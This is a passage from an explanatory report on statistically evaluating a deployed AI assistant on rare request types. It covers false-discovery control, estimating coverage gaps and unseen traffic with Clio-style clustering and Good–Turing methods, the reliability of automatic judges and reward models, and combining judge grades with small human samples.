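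The chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly with the number of tests. If each of m independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^m. As *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) notes, this exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100.

One remedy is to limit the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests. The simplest way is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.0125% for each of 400 types. A type with 20 judgements would then need at least 9 failures before the evaluator could report it. But a type that fails 30% of the time, as medicine questions do, reaches 9 failures in only 11% of samples of 20.

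Another approach is to accept a few false alarms but limit the false discovery rate, which is their average share of the reported types. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this using p-values. Here, a type's p-value is the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed if its true failure rate were only 10%. For 400 types and a limit of 10%, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 × k/400, and reports the first k types. Seven failures in 20 give a p-value of 0.0024, which is low enough to report only if at least ten types do that badly.

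A fresh sample helps as well. A request type that looked bad by chance will average only 2 failures in 20 new answers. The new estimate has to come from the new answers alone, because adding the old ones would keep part of the original bad luck in it.

The next table compares these approaches when the true failure rate is 30% for 20 of the 400 request types and 10% for the other 380. The figures are averages over many repeated evaluations.

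| A type is reported if it has | Weak types found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 5 failures in 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| at least 7 failures in 20 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| at least 9 failures in 20 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| at least 5 in 20, and at least 5 in 20 fresh answers | 11.6 | 0.7 |

The second look finds more of the weak types than a cut-off of 7 and gives slightly fewer false alarms. It adds about 630 judgements to the original 8,000, because the evaluator rechecks only the suspected types. For a very rare type, though, the logs may not contain 20 more requests.

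False alarms are especially common when a language model does the searching. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new requests. Without statistical tests, the search methods had false discovery rates between about 40% and 95%. Reserving half of the requests for testing suspected patterns and applying a false-discovery control lowered the rate to around the 10% target. The methods also found 36% fewer real patterns on average, partly because the control requires stronger evidence.

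In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured how much a second sample helps. They split each set of test questions in two, looked for groups with unusual error rates in the first half, and kept only those that still differed by at least 10 points in the same direction in the second half. To count false alarms, they shuffled the errors at random so that any pattern had to be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone produced at least one false pattern in about 5% to 7% of trials, and the check on the second half cut this to about 1.5%. Their own method for the first half, which sets its threshold by comparing real groups with randomly shuffled ones, gave more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg both before and after the check.

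The method used by Repantis and colleagues missed most real differences of moderate size. With 55 to 80 questions in each half, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points before the method confirmed it 80% of the time. They found no weak groups in samples from two public benchmarks, but they acknowledge that differences of 5 to 15 points could still exist.

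## How can an evaluator find request types with too little feedback?

All of these tests compare request types that people have already judged. A type without judgements has no measured failure rate, so the tests can't flag it. It is a coverage gap, meaning a request type with too few human judgements for the decision that depends on it. To find coverage gaps, an evaluator has to start from what users ask for and then check how much of it people have judged.

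### From a traffic sample to a list of gaps

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations from the deployed model's logs.
2. Have a language model write a short description of each request.
3. Group the descriptions by meaning, or match them to a fixed list of request types.
4. Divide the number of conversations in each group by the sample size to estimate the group's traffic share.
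5. Sort the existing human judgements into the same groups and count them.
6. Flag every group whose count is below a minimum set in advance.

Anthropic automated the first four steps in Clio, the system behind its Economic Index. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into as many groups as the analyst chooses. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then names the group. It also arranges the groups under broader headings.

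Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each. An evaluator who can pay for only a few hundred expert judgements can therefore still afford to process a very large sample of traffic.

Clio's descriptions are fairly accurate. Reviewers approved 93% of the summaries of 100 random conversations, and most of the errors were in long conversations whose summaries left out some of the user's requests. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct one of 20 topics. Those topics averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so the test provides little evidence about request types that occur only a few times. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can group rare, unusual topics poorly.

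The sampling method affects each request type's measured share of traffic. Sampling the model's replies gives long conversations more weight than sampling whole conversations does. If programming conversations average ten replies and medicine conversations two, the ratio of programming to medicine will be five times as high in a sample of replies as in a sample of conversations. When people rate single replies, the evaluator should count replies in the traffic sample too. The sample also has to include seasonal peaks, such as the one in tax questions, and the users the evaluation is meant to cover. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published usage figures, which probably lowers the share of some professional requests.

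The minimum in the last step depends on the decision. Suppose the owner of the invented assistant wants a standard error of at most 5 percentage points for each type. Then 100 judgements are always enough, because the standard error is largest when half of the answers fail, and even then it is √(0.25/100), or 5 points. After a million turns at a 0.6% rating rate, only medicine questions, with 30 ratings, fall below that minimum. If the owner instead wants to rule out a rate of dangerous advice above 1%, each type needs about 300 judgements with no dangerous answers among them, and contract questions, with 270 ratings, also fall short.

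The owner should count different kinds of judgement separately, because thirty thumbs-up clicks on answers about medicine cannot replace grades from a pharmacist. Judgements of an earlier version of the assistant may no longer apply to the current one.

### How finely to divide the requests

Suppose the owner splits contract questions equally into employment, tenancy and sales contracts. Each new type has 90 ratings, so all three fall below the minimum of 100, even though the total number of ratings hasn't changed. Splitting a type is worth the loss of precision if the assistant might fail more often on one part than on another, or if someone has to make a decision about one part alone. Jung and colleagues faced the same choice when they chose 400 groups for their LMArena votes. A hierarchy like Clio's helps because the evaluator can count judgements at several levels. A shortage across all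 contract questions is more serious than one that appears only after splitting them.

Requests can be rare in ways other than topic. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, distinguishes rarity by language, culture, specialist field and time. It cites evidence that models do worse on messages in Indian languages typed in Latin letters than on the same languages in their own scripts, even when the models seem to have understood the request. If an evaluator grouped requests only by topic, a drug question typed this way would be counted with drug questions in English. Hundreds of judgements of the English answers would then hide the fact that nobody had judged answers to questions typed this way. The evaluator can avoid this by recording the language as well as the topic, but 400 topics in 15 languages make 6,000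 groups, most of them nearly empty.

Clio's groups describe how people use a model, whereas *From Rankings to Insights* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds a taxonomy for evaluation, as part of a system called Feedbacker. The taxonomy began as a small hand-made tree covering six domains: writing, role-play, knowledge, coding, mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4o then attached descriptive tags to a large set of real requests from Chatbot Arena, and a language model added the tags to the tree one at a time. At each level, the model compared the tag with the existing categories and either matched it to one, added it beside them or placed it under one of them. In the last case, it repeated the comparison one level down, so it never had to process the whole tree.

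The model then cleaned up the tree by splitting tags that combined two ideas, merging duplicates and removing rare concepts. The last step keeps the tree readable, but an evaluator looking for coverage gaps should skip it because they need those rare concepts.

Many tags had too few real requests for a test, so Wang and colleagues generated new ones. A model was given the tags of one real request and details from three others, and wrote a new request that fitted the tags. Other models checked the result. The test has 3,343 requests and 2,082 tags, with at least 19 requests per tag. The average request therefore counts towards at least 11.8 tags (2,082 × 19 / 3,343). This means that results for different tags overlap a good deal, and a few unusual requests can affect many of them.

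Wang and colleagues chose 19 after an experiment with tags that had more than 32 requests. They drew random subsets of these requests, ranked 17 models on each subset and compared the rankings. With 19 requests per subset, the average rank correlation was above 0.9. This probably overstates how reliable 19 requests are, because two subsets of 19 from a pool of 33 share about 11 requests on average. The models also ranged from 3.8 billion to 671 billion parameters, so many were easy to tell apart.

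They also tested three pairs of similar models on request types with more than 100 requests. Across all types, the winner on 19 requests matched the winner on the full set 82% to 89% of the time, depending on the pair. On the worst type for each pair, it matched only 35% to 55% of the time. Nineteen requests may be enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but they can't reliably show which of two similar models is better on a particular request type.

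Feedbacker can still help an evaluator find request types worth checking. GPT-4o ranked sixth overall but first on XML, a structured data format, and fifth on markup languages, the broader category that contains XML. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned the model for XML. The result could also be chance, since ranking 17 models on 2,082 tags will produce some odd first places. An automatic judge gave all the scores, so Feedbacker supplies requests for rare types but no human judgements of the answers. It also does not measure how common each type is, but an evaluator could use its tag tree to measure each type's share of traffic in their own logs.

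### Estimating what the sample missed

A sample of 10,000 conversations will miss some request types altogether. The evaluator can still estimate their combined share of traffic, called the unseen mass, with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that now bears his name and Alan Turing's. If f(1) is the number of types that appear exactly once in a sample of n conversations, then

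unseen mass ≈ f(1) / n

With 400 such types in 10,000 conversations, the unseen mass is about 4%. If we set one conversation aside, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 if it occurred only once in the sample, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 conversations. A new conversation should therefore belong to an unseen type about 4% of the time. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.3 percentage points.

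The same reasoning covers types that appear in the sample but only a few times. If a type occurred five times, setting one of its conversations aside leaves four. The traffic share of types seen four times is therefore about 5 × f(5) / n, where f(5) is the number of types seen five times. Adding up the shares of all types seen fewer than t times gives

thinly covered mass ≈ [1 × f(1) + 2 × f(2) + … + t × f(t)] / n

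Suppose 400 types appear once, 150 twice, 90 three times, 60 four times and 44 five times. The table compares the Good–Turing estimate with the plug-in estimate, which is each type's share of the sample.

| Times seen | Number of types | Plug-in share | Good–Turing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 400 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 90 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 60 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
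| Fewer than 5 | | 12.1% | 14.3% |

If people judged one answer in each of these conversations, about 14.3% of traffic would belong to types with fewer than five judgements. The plug-in estimate is lower because it gives no weight to types the sample missed.

The evaluator can't tell from the unseen mass which types are missing, but can find some of them by drawing another 1,000 conversations. About 40 of these should belong to types absent from the first sample. If the number is very different, something is wrong with the sampling or the grouping.

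Grouping errors can distort the estimate. If the model mistakenly gives each of 100 ordinary requests its own label, f(1) rises from 400 to 500 and the unseen mass from 4% to 5%. The k-means algorithm tends to make the estimate too low. It assigns every conversation to one of k groups, so an unusual request usually ends up in a larger group and few groups contain a single conversation. The formula would then give an unseen mass near zero even if the sample had missed many rare types. For a Good–Turing estimate, the evaluator needs either a fixed list of types or a method that can add a new type when a request fits none of the existing ones.

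### How much does "blind-spot mass" show?

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply this idea to machine learning in general. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states that appear in the data fewer than a chosen number of times, where a state corresponds to a request type. With a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of 94.9% for both readings from wearable motion sensors and data from 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that thin coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning, but they did not test any language models.

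Blind-spot mass depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. A public set of 1,533 sensor recordings was first divided into 14 states, one for each activity. Adding the angle of the sensor raised the number of states to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. The 94.9% for wearables comes from other recordings, which were divided more finely still. If every recording counted as its own state, blind-spot mass would be 100%.

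In the hospital data, a state was the first four digits of a patient's main diagnosis code. A blind-spot mass of 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 patients had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The other 14 patients had at most two diagnoses among them. Almost any detailed list of diagnoses would give a high figure with so few patients, so the match between the two data sets is weak evidence for a general rule.

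Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated all their results from plug-in shares. States missing from the data therefore add nothing to the reported figures, just as unseen request types add nothing to the 12.1% estimate above. The figures are probably too low for any given division into states.

Thin coverage also does not mean poor performance. Pal and colleagues write overall accuracy as a weighted average:

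accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on thinly covered states

Here B is the blind-spot mass. The equation holds for any model and doesn't measure how well the model does on the thinly covered states, but it does show how much an evaluator can fail to know. Suppose nobody has judged the types that make up 14.3% of traffic, and 95% of answers on the remaining types are good. The overall share of good answers could then range from 81.4%, if every unjudged answer is bad, to 95.7%, if every one is good.

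### When users volunteer the judgements

The Good–Turing formula assumes a random sample of traffic, but users choose which answers to rate. Applied to thumbs ratings, the formula estimates the chance that the next rating will concern a type nobody has rated before. Suppose users of the hypothetical assistant rate thousands of email edits and programming answers and hundreds of contract answers, but no medicine answers. No type has exactly one rating, so the formula estimates that chance as zero, even though 0.5% of requests concern medicine.

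An evaluator can estimate each request type's share of traffic from a random sample of conversations and count its judgements in the feedback. For each sampled conversation, the evaluator looks up how many judgements its type has. If 1,500 of 10,000 conversations belong to types with fewer than 100 judgements, about 15% of traffic has too little feedback. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points.

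This estimate needs no Good–Turing correction, because the evaluator doesn't use the traffic sample to decide which types have enough judgements. Some types with too little feedback will be absent from the sample and others will be slightly overrepresented, but these errors cancel out on average. The evaluator must still sort both sets of data by the same rules and count a type with no feedback as having zero judgements. Good–Turing can still help estimate how much traffic belongs to types missing from the list of gaps.

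### Other signs of a weak request type

A list of gaps may contain hundreds of types, so the evaluator needs to decide which to examine first. Complaints and rephrased requests in users' next messages are one clue. The Google study of its coding assistant found that these are more common than thumbs ratings, so a rare type may have several complaints before its first rating, though a lack of complaints proves little.

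Disagreement between automatic judges is another clue, because when two judges give the same answer different grades, at least one must be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in each group with how concerning a Claude model rated the group. The two measures correlated at 0.71. In the groups where they differed, the classifiers often flagged harmless résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Agreement is less informative, because two judges can make the same mistake.

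Researchers have also developed methods that search for groups with high error rates, called slice finding or slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines a slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin. Its members should also be similar enough for a person to see what they have in common. The invented assistant fails on 6.6% of requests overall, so with a margin of 10 percentage points, medicine questions at 30% would qualify and contract questions at 15% would not.

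*CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting language-model systems after changes, describes two ways to search for groups of failures. A decision tree splits the judged answers by properties such as topic or length until some branches contain mostly failures, with each answer in only one branch. A lattice search tests combinations of properties for statistical significance, and its groups can overlap. Both methods need the relevant property to have been recorded, so neither will find that the model fails in Welsh if nobody noted the language of each request.

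Newer methods use embeddings to find groups without such records, but most of the evidence comes from outside open-ended conversation. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for detailed differences between language models, earlier methods mainly dealt with image classification and a few narrow language tasks such as detecting sentiment. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied models that classify comments as toxic or harmless. Its method selects a few of a model's errors, and a person labels whether each belongs to a particular pattern, such as mistakes about comments on one demographic group. The method works best when it selects the errors that are hardest to place. For several patterns, it reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels.

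That saving applies to sorting errors that the researchers already knew about. For a deployed assistant, someone first has to judge the answers to find the errors. If people have judged ten medicine answers and found three failures, there are only three errors to sort. Slice discovery is therefore most useful within common request types, where it can find a weak subtype among thousands of judged answers.

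The results of an automated search for groups with high error rates need checking, because searching many combinations of conditions produces false alarms. Repantis and colleagues ran a search program called SliceLine on LongBench v2, a test with long documents. It found a group of questions with a 93% error rate, in which the document was relatively short, shared many words with the question, and contained few names. The researchers treat such groups as candidates for further testing and do not claim that any of these conditions causes the errors.

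### Groups that privacy rules hide

A request that few people make can identify the person who made it, so companies often remove small groups from usage data. Clio keeps a group only if it exceeds minimum numbers of conversations and separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues publish neither number. They also withhold the number of groups, because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, mentions a minimum of 50 conversations, but only as an example.

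If the minimum were 50, a sample of 10,000 conversations would hide every type that made up less than about 0.5% of the sample. The invented assistant's medicine questions are at that limit and would disappear from about half of such samples. With a million conversations, the limit would fall to 0.005%, unless the evaluator also divided the requests more finely. The minimum number of accounts can hide a type even when it has plenty of conversations. A pharmacy whose staff share one account could ask thousands of questions about drug interactions, and those questions would still be removed if few other customers asked about the subject.

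Outside evaluators face these limits in several kinds of data. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first Economic Index paper, applied Clio's minimums to a fixed list of work tasks, so a rare task can be missing from the results even though it was on the list. Anthropic also gives outside researchers descriptions and counts of groups through a programme called Anthropic Insights, after removing the small groups. If a request type is missing from such data, it may be rare or absent, and evaluators cannot tell which from the data alone.

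Removing small groups also makes a Good–Turing estimate impossible, because it deletes the types seen only a few times. The company could calculate the estimate before removing the groups and publish only the total. It could also publish the combined share of all removed groups, so readers would know, for example, that 12% of the sampled conversations belonged to types too small to show.

When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it does not apply the minimums, and only a few authorised staff can see the results. A company could give its own evaluators similar access to find coverage gaps. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. An evaluator who already suspects a gap can search for that type of request directly. Before the 2024 US elections,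 Anthropic used a model to check whether each conversation concerned US politics or voting, and then grouped only those that did. The owner of the invented assistant could do the same with questions about medicines. A million conversations would contain about 5,000 of them, enough to separate dosages, side effects and drug interactions and to see which of the three nobody has judged.

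## Can automatic judges replace people on rare requests?

The owner of the invented assistant might be able to pay a pharmacist to grade 50 of the 5,000 medicine answers in a million conversations. An automatic judge could grade all 5,000 at a small fraction of the price, including those that no user rated. However, evaluators usually check a judge's accuracy on requests for which they already have plenty of human judgements, so they know least about its accuracy on rare requests, where they need the judge most.

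According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), researchers usually collect expert ratings on a convenient set of answers, compare them with the automatic judge's, and rely on the judge alone once agreement passes some threshold. But agreement can vary widely even within one task. Kim cites a study that compared a model's ratings with experts' on 21 aspects of empathic communication. Agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scales.

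An overall agreement rate hides such differences when one request type is rare. If a judge agreed with people on only 50% of the assistant's medicine answers but 90% of its other answers, the overall rate would still be 89.8%.

### Judges on unfamiliar requests

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on data unlike their training data. They used six public collections of preferences between answers, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each collection, they trained a small model on half of the training data, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then tested both models on new comparisons from the same collection and on the other two collections in its category.

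The larger model's advantage often didn't carry over to other collections. In one case, it was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than the small model on the collection it was trained on, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. Le and colleagues think that training pulls a model towards features specific to one collection, so they designed a method that limits how much training can change the model's internal representations. The method gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one model trained this way beat the small model by 0.33 points on its own collection and by 4.69 points on a second, then did 2.61 points worse than the small model on a third.

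These experiments are only indirect evidence about rare request types, because the collections differ in annotators and rating rules as well as requests, and the larger models learned from another model's labels. The experiments do show that a reward model's good result on held-out data from one source is weak evidence of how well it will do on data from another.

A judge can also fail because a request calls for an unusual kind of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 test cases, each with four answers to the same question in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that only that answer would suit. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", the short, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while the long, casual one suits a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

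The best of 24 reward models preferred the right answer in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick the right answer out of all four, the highest score was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covers style more than correctness, and AI models wrote the requests, although the researchers checked a random 20% of the data by hand. The results suggest that reward models often favour a generally good answer over the one a particular request calls for. That would matter most for specialised requests, where a good answer may look quite different from a typical one.

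Meta's developers had similar problems with a deployed product, a chatbot that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of it. Annotators chatted with the characters and chose the better of two replies, and the developers trained reward models on these choices. A reward model trained on data up to November 18, 2024 matched the annotators' choices in only 54.6% of comparisons in the next batch of chats, barely better than guessing. After the developers added that batch to the training data, agreement rose to 66.9%. The annotation guidelines had hardly changed between batches, so even ordinary changes in conversations can make a judge much less accurate.

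One of their reward models also favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi. The developers collected extra human preferences to correct this and added examples of the failure to the chatbot's training. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. They could correct the reward model because they noticed the problem and could find people to judge Hindi replies.

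### Scores that depend on the type of request

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users would click thumbs-up on an answer. The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict clicks fairly well by identifying the use, without assessing the answer.

They do not publish the ratios, but invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose users like 90% of the role-play answers they rate and 60% of the medicine answers, and each type supplies half of the ratings. A model could give every role-play answer the same high score and every medicine answer the same low score. If we drew one liked and one disliked answer at random, the liked one would have the higher score 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Among medicine answers alone, that figure would be 50%, the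 same as random guessing.

The timing of clicks caused another bias. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then clicked it on the concrete answer that followed. The models learned to favour long answers over questions. When someone asks about a medicine, the best first reply may be to ask their age or what other drugs they take.

A judge's scores can differ widely from what users do, as they did for the chatbot's twelfth version. The reward model preferred the new version to the old one 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. In a seven-day trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two preference rates as a warning, and they try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

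Scores for different requests may not be on the same scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same request, using the Bradley–Terry formula. This training uses only the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't ensure that a score of 3 on a medicine question is equivalent to a 3 on an email edit.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how rankings change when models are scored on different kinds of requests. They split 356 requests into long and short ones, and separately into two groups of topics. They gave each of five language models one of these four sets at random and ranked the models by average score. Depending on the reward model, 0 to 12 of 20 such assignments produced a different ranking from the one based on all 356 requests. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having every model answer the same requests. It would not be safe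 to compare average scores from two companies' logs, because their users ask for different things.

Comparing one model's scores across request types is also risky. In one data set, differences between requests accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. A low average score for medicine answers may therefore reflect the judge more than the quality of the answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same request. This made the scores worse at identifying good answers in another data set, where human ratings did vary between requests, because some of the difference between requests reflected real quality.

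### Checking a judge when few people can

Researchers found these failures by comparing automatic judges with people, but few people are qualified to judge responses to some rare requests. *Position*, a paper by Johnson, Hamna and colleagues published by Microsoft, examines this problem for text-to-image models. Researchers normally validate an automatic image metric by checking whether it favours the images that people prefer. In two case studies with marginalised communities, this approach failed for concepts that are rare in the models' training data.

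One reason was that the annotators needed knowledge of the community, which made it hard to collect many judgements. The other was that the researchers struggled to obtain images ranging from good to bad. If a model almost always draws a concept wrongly, people can say which image is less wrong, but their choices don't show whether the metric would score a good one highly. Similarly, if nearly all the assistant's answers about a rare drug are wrong, a pharmacist's grades wouldn't show whether the judge would pass a correct one. Two case studies can't show how common this problem is, but the evaluator could avoid it by asking the pharmacist to write some correct answers for the judge to grade.

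A single human grade per answer may also be too noisy to check an automatic judge. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the replies in each pair, then trained a reward model on the pairs where the choice was unanimous. The model's score against one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59.0% after training, but its score on pairs where all three annotators agreed rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. The annotators were judging how engaging the replies were, which is a matter of taste. Factual grades should be less noisy, but an evaluator with one human grade per rare answer could still fail to tell a better judge from a worse one.

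### A search engine where rare queries gained most

Model-written judgements can still help with rare requests. Walmart's sponsored search chooses which advertised products to show for a query. Its earlier search model learned from clicks, which are scarce or absent for queries such as "MagSafe charger for iPhone 15 Pro Max". Rokon, Desai and colleagues (*Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data*, 2026) replaced the clicks with relevance labels from three automatic judges. The smallest judge labelled the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to larger judges. The resulting training set had more than 240 million examples from 4 million queries.

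The researchers measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten highest-ranked products are in the best possible order and lower when relevant products are missing or too far down.

| Query frequency | Test queries | Trained on clicks | Trained on model-written labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,439 | 0.913 | 0.959 |
| Medium | 21,185 | 0.893 | 0.934 |
| Rare | 7,679 | 0.830 | 0.886 |

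Two trained human annotators from outside the company graded each product in this test, and a third settled disagreements. None of the test queries appeared in the training data. The gain on rare queries therefore holds by human standards and doesn't just reflect the search model learning to score well with the automatic judges. The new system still did worse on rare queries than the old one had on common queries.

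It is less clear how much of the gain came from the labels, because the new system also learned in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. Better labels alone evidently did not produce the improvement. When the researchers trained the model on all the examples mixed together in a single stage, it scored 0.843 over all queries, below the 0.878 of the click-trained model, which had also learned in a single stage.

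The judges also had advantages that a judge of medical answers may lack. Walmart's developers had adapted them to this task, and their labels matched those of trained annotators 89.1% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude 3, two general-purpose models that had not been adapted, matched only 68% and 70% of the time, though newer models might do better. Judging a rare query is also much like judging a common one, because both involve deciding whether a product fits a description. Grading an answer about a drug interaction takes knowledge that grading an email edit does not, so experience with common requests is less likely to help.

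### Correcting a judge with a few human judgements

An evaluator who cannot trust the judge alone can combine it with a small human sample through a method called prediction-powered inference. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, explain and extend it. The judge grades a large number of answers, and people grade a random sample of the same kind. The answers that both have graded show how far the judge is off on average:

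corrected failure rate = judge's failure rate on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the shared answers

Suppose the judge marks 20% of the assistant's 5,000 medicine answers as failures. People then check 50 of the 5,000, chosen at random, and find 15 failures where the judge found 10. The judge undercounts failures by 5 in 50, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 10% = 30%.

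The human sample alone also gives 30%, because the judge failed 20% of the shared answers, the same rate as on all 5,000. The two estimates differ when the sample is unrepresentative. If the judge had failed 12 of the 50 shared answers instead of 10, the sample would probably contain a higher proportion of bad answers than the full 5,000. The correction would then be 3 in 50, or 6%, and the corrected estimate would be 26%.

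The standard error depends on how often people and the judge disagree. Suppose they disagree on 9 of the 50 answers: people fail 7 that the judge passes, and the judge fails 2 that people pass. The difference between the two grades is then 1 for seven answers, −1 for two and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.10 and its variance is 9/50 − 0.10² = 0.17. Adding the small chance error in the judge's own average gives

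standard error = √(0.17/50 + 0.20 × 0.80/5,000) ≈ 5.9 percentage points

The 50 human judgements alone would give a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/50), or 6.5 percentage points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but grading all 5,000 answers with the judge reduces the standard error by only about a tenth.

A judge that often disagrees with people can make the estimate less precise than one based on human judgements alone. To prevent this, the evaluator can multiply the judge's grades by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and the evaluator can choose the value that minimizes the standard error. In every case in the next table, people find 15 failures in the 50 shared answers and the judge finds 10, but the number of answers they disagree on varies.

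| Disagreements in 50 | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Human judgements alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 points | 4.2 points | 118 |
| 9 | 5.9 points | 5.4 points | 71 |
| 15 | 7.6 points | 6.3 points | 52 |

With 15 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.25, and the judge adds the equivalent of two human judgements to the 50. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the real gain may be slightly smaller.

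The method's intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small evaluations. If people and the judge agreed on all 50 answers, the correction's estimated standard error would be zero, although the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 5.8%. The formula assumes that the shared answers are a random sample, so if the owner uses the judge's scores to choose which answers people grade, the calculation has to account for that. Because the human grades are the standard, the corrected estimate will still miss any wrong dosage that people overlook.

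### Correcting each request type separately

The human-labeled sample used to correct an automatic judge has to include the rare request type. Suppose a judge is accurate on email, programming and contracts but underestimates the failure rate for medicine by 10 points. If medicine makes up 0.5% of traffic, a correction based on all requests would average 0.05 points. That would correct the overall failure rate but leave almost all of the error in the rate for medicine.

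Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the requests into groups before sampling. They calculate a correction and a value of λ for each group, then combine the groups by their share of traffic. A judge might reliably check an answer about the capital of France, for example, but not one about the best way to cook a hamburger, so it can have more weight in the first group than in the second. They prove that, in large samples, grouping makes the overall average at least as precise as it would be without groups. The owner also gets a separate estimate for medicine, but its quality is limited by the human judgements of medicine answers used to calculate it.

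### How many human judgements a judge can save

Kim provides a formula for planning this kind of study. Let n* be the number of human judgements the evaluator would need without a judge, and let N be the number of answers the judge grades. R² is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's grades can predict, from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. The number of human judgements still needed is

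n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)]

As the judge grades more answers (N), the number of human reviews needed (n) falls towards n*(1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and the judge's R² is 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, the study needs 65 human reviews, and more ratings could never reduce that below 60.

R² can be low even when agreement sounds high. In the medicine example with 9 disagreements, people and the judge agree on 82% of the answers, but R² is only about 0.30. Most answers are good, so two graders who pass most of them will often agree by chance. If the owner would otherwise need 100 human judgements of medicine answers, this judge reduces that number to 71.

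To use the formula, the owner has to know R² for medicine, and measuring it takes human judgements of medicine answers. Using the R² from common requests instead can lead the owner to collect far too few. If the judge's R² is 0.70 on email edits and the owner assumes the same for medicine, the formula gives 31 judgements. If the true R² for medicine is 0.30, those 31 judgements and the judge's 5,000 grades are together worth only about 44 human judgements, less than half of the 100 the owner planned for.

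## Can votes on common requests be used to rank models on rare ones?

An evaluator with few judgements on a rare request type can also draw on judgements of other types. A model that writes good Python and JavaScript will probably write good SQL, so votes on its Python and JavaScript are some evidence about its SQL. Statisticians call this pooling. It makes the estimate more precise, but only if the rare type resembles the types the evaluator draws on.

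### Moving a small sample towards the average

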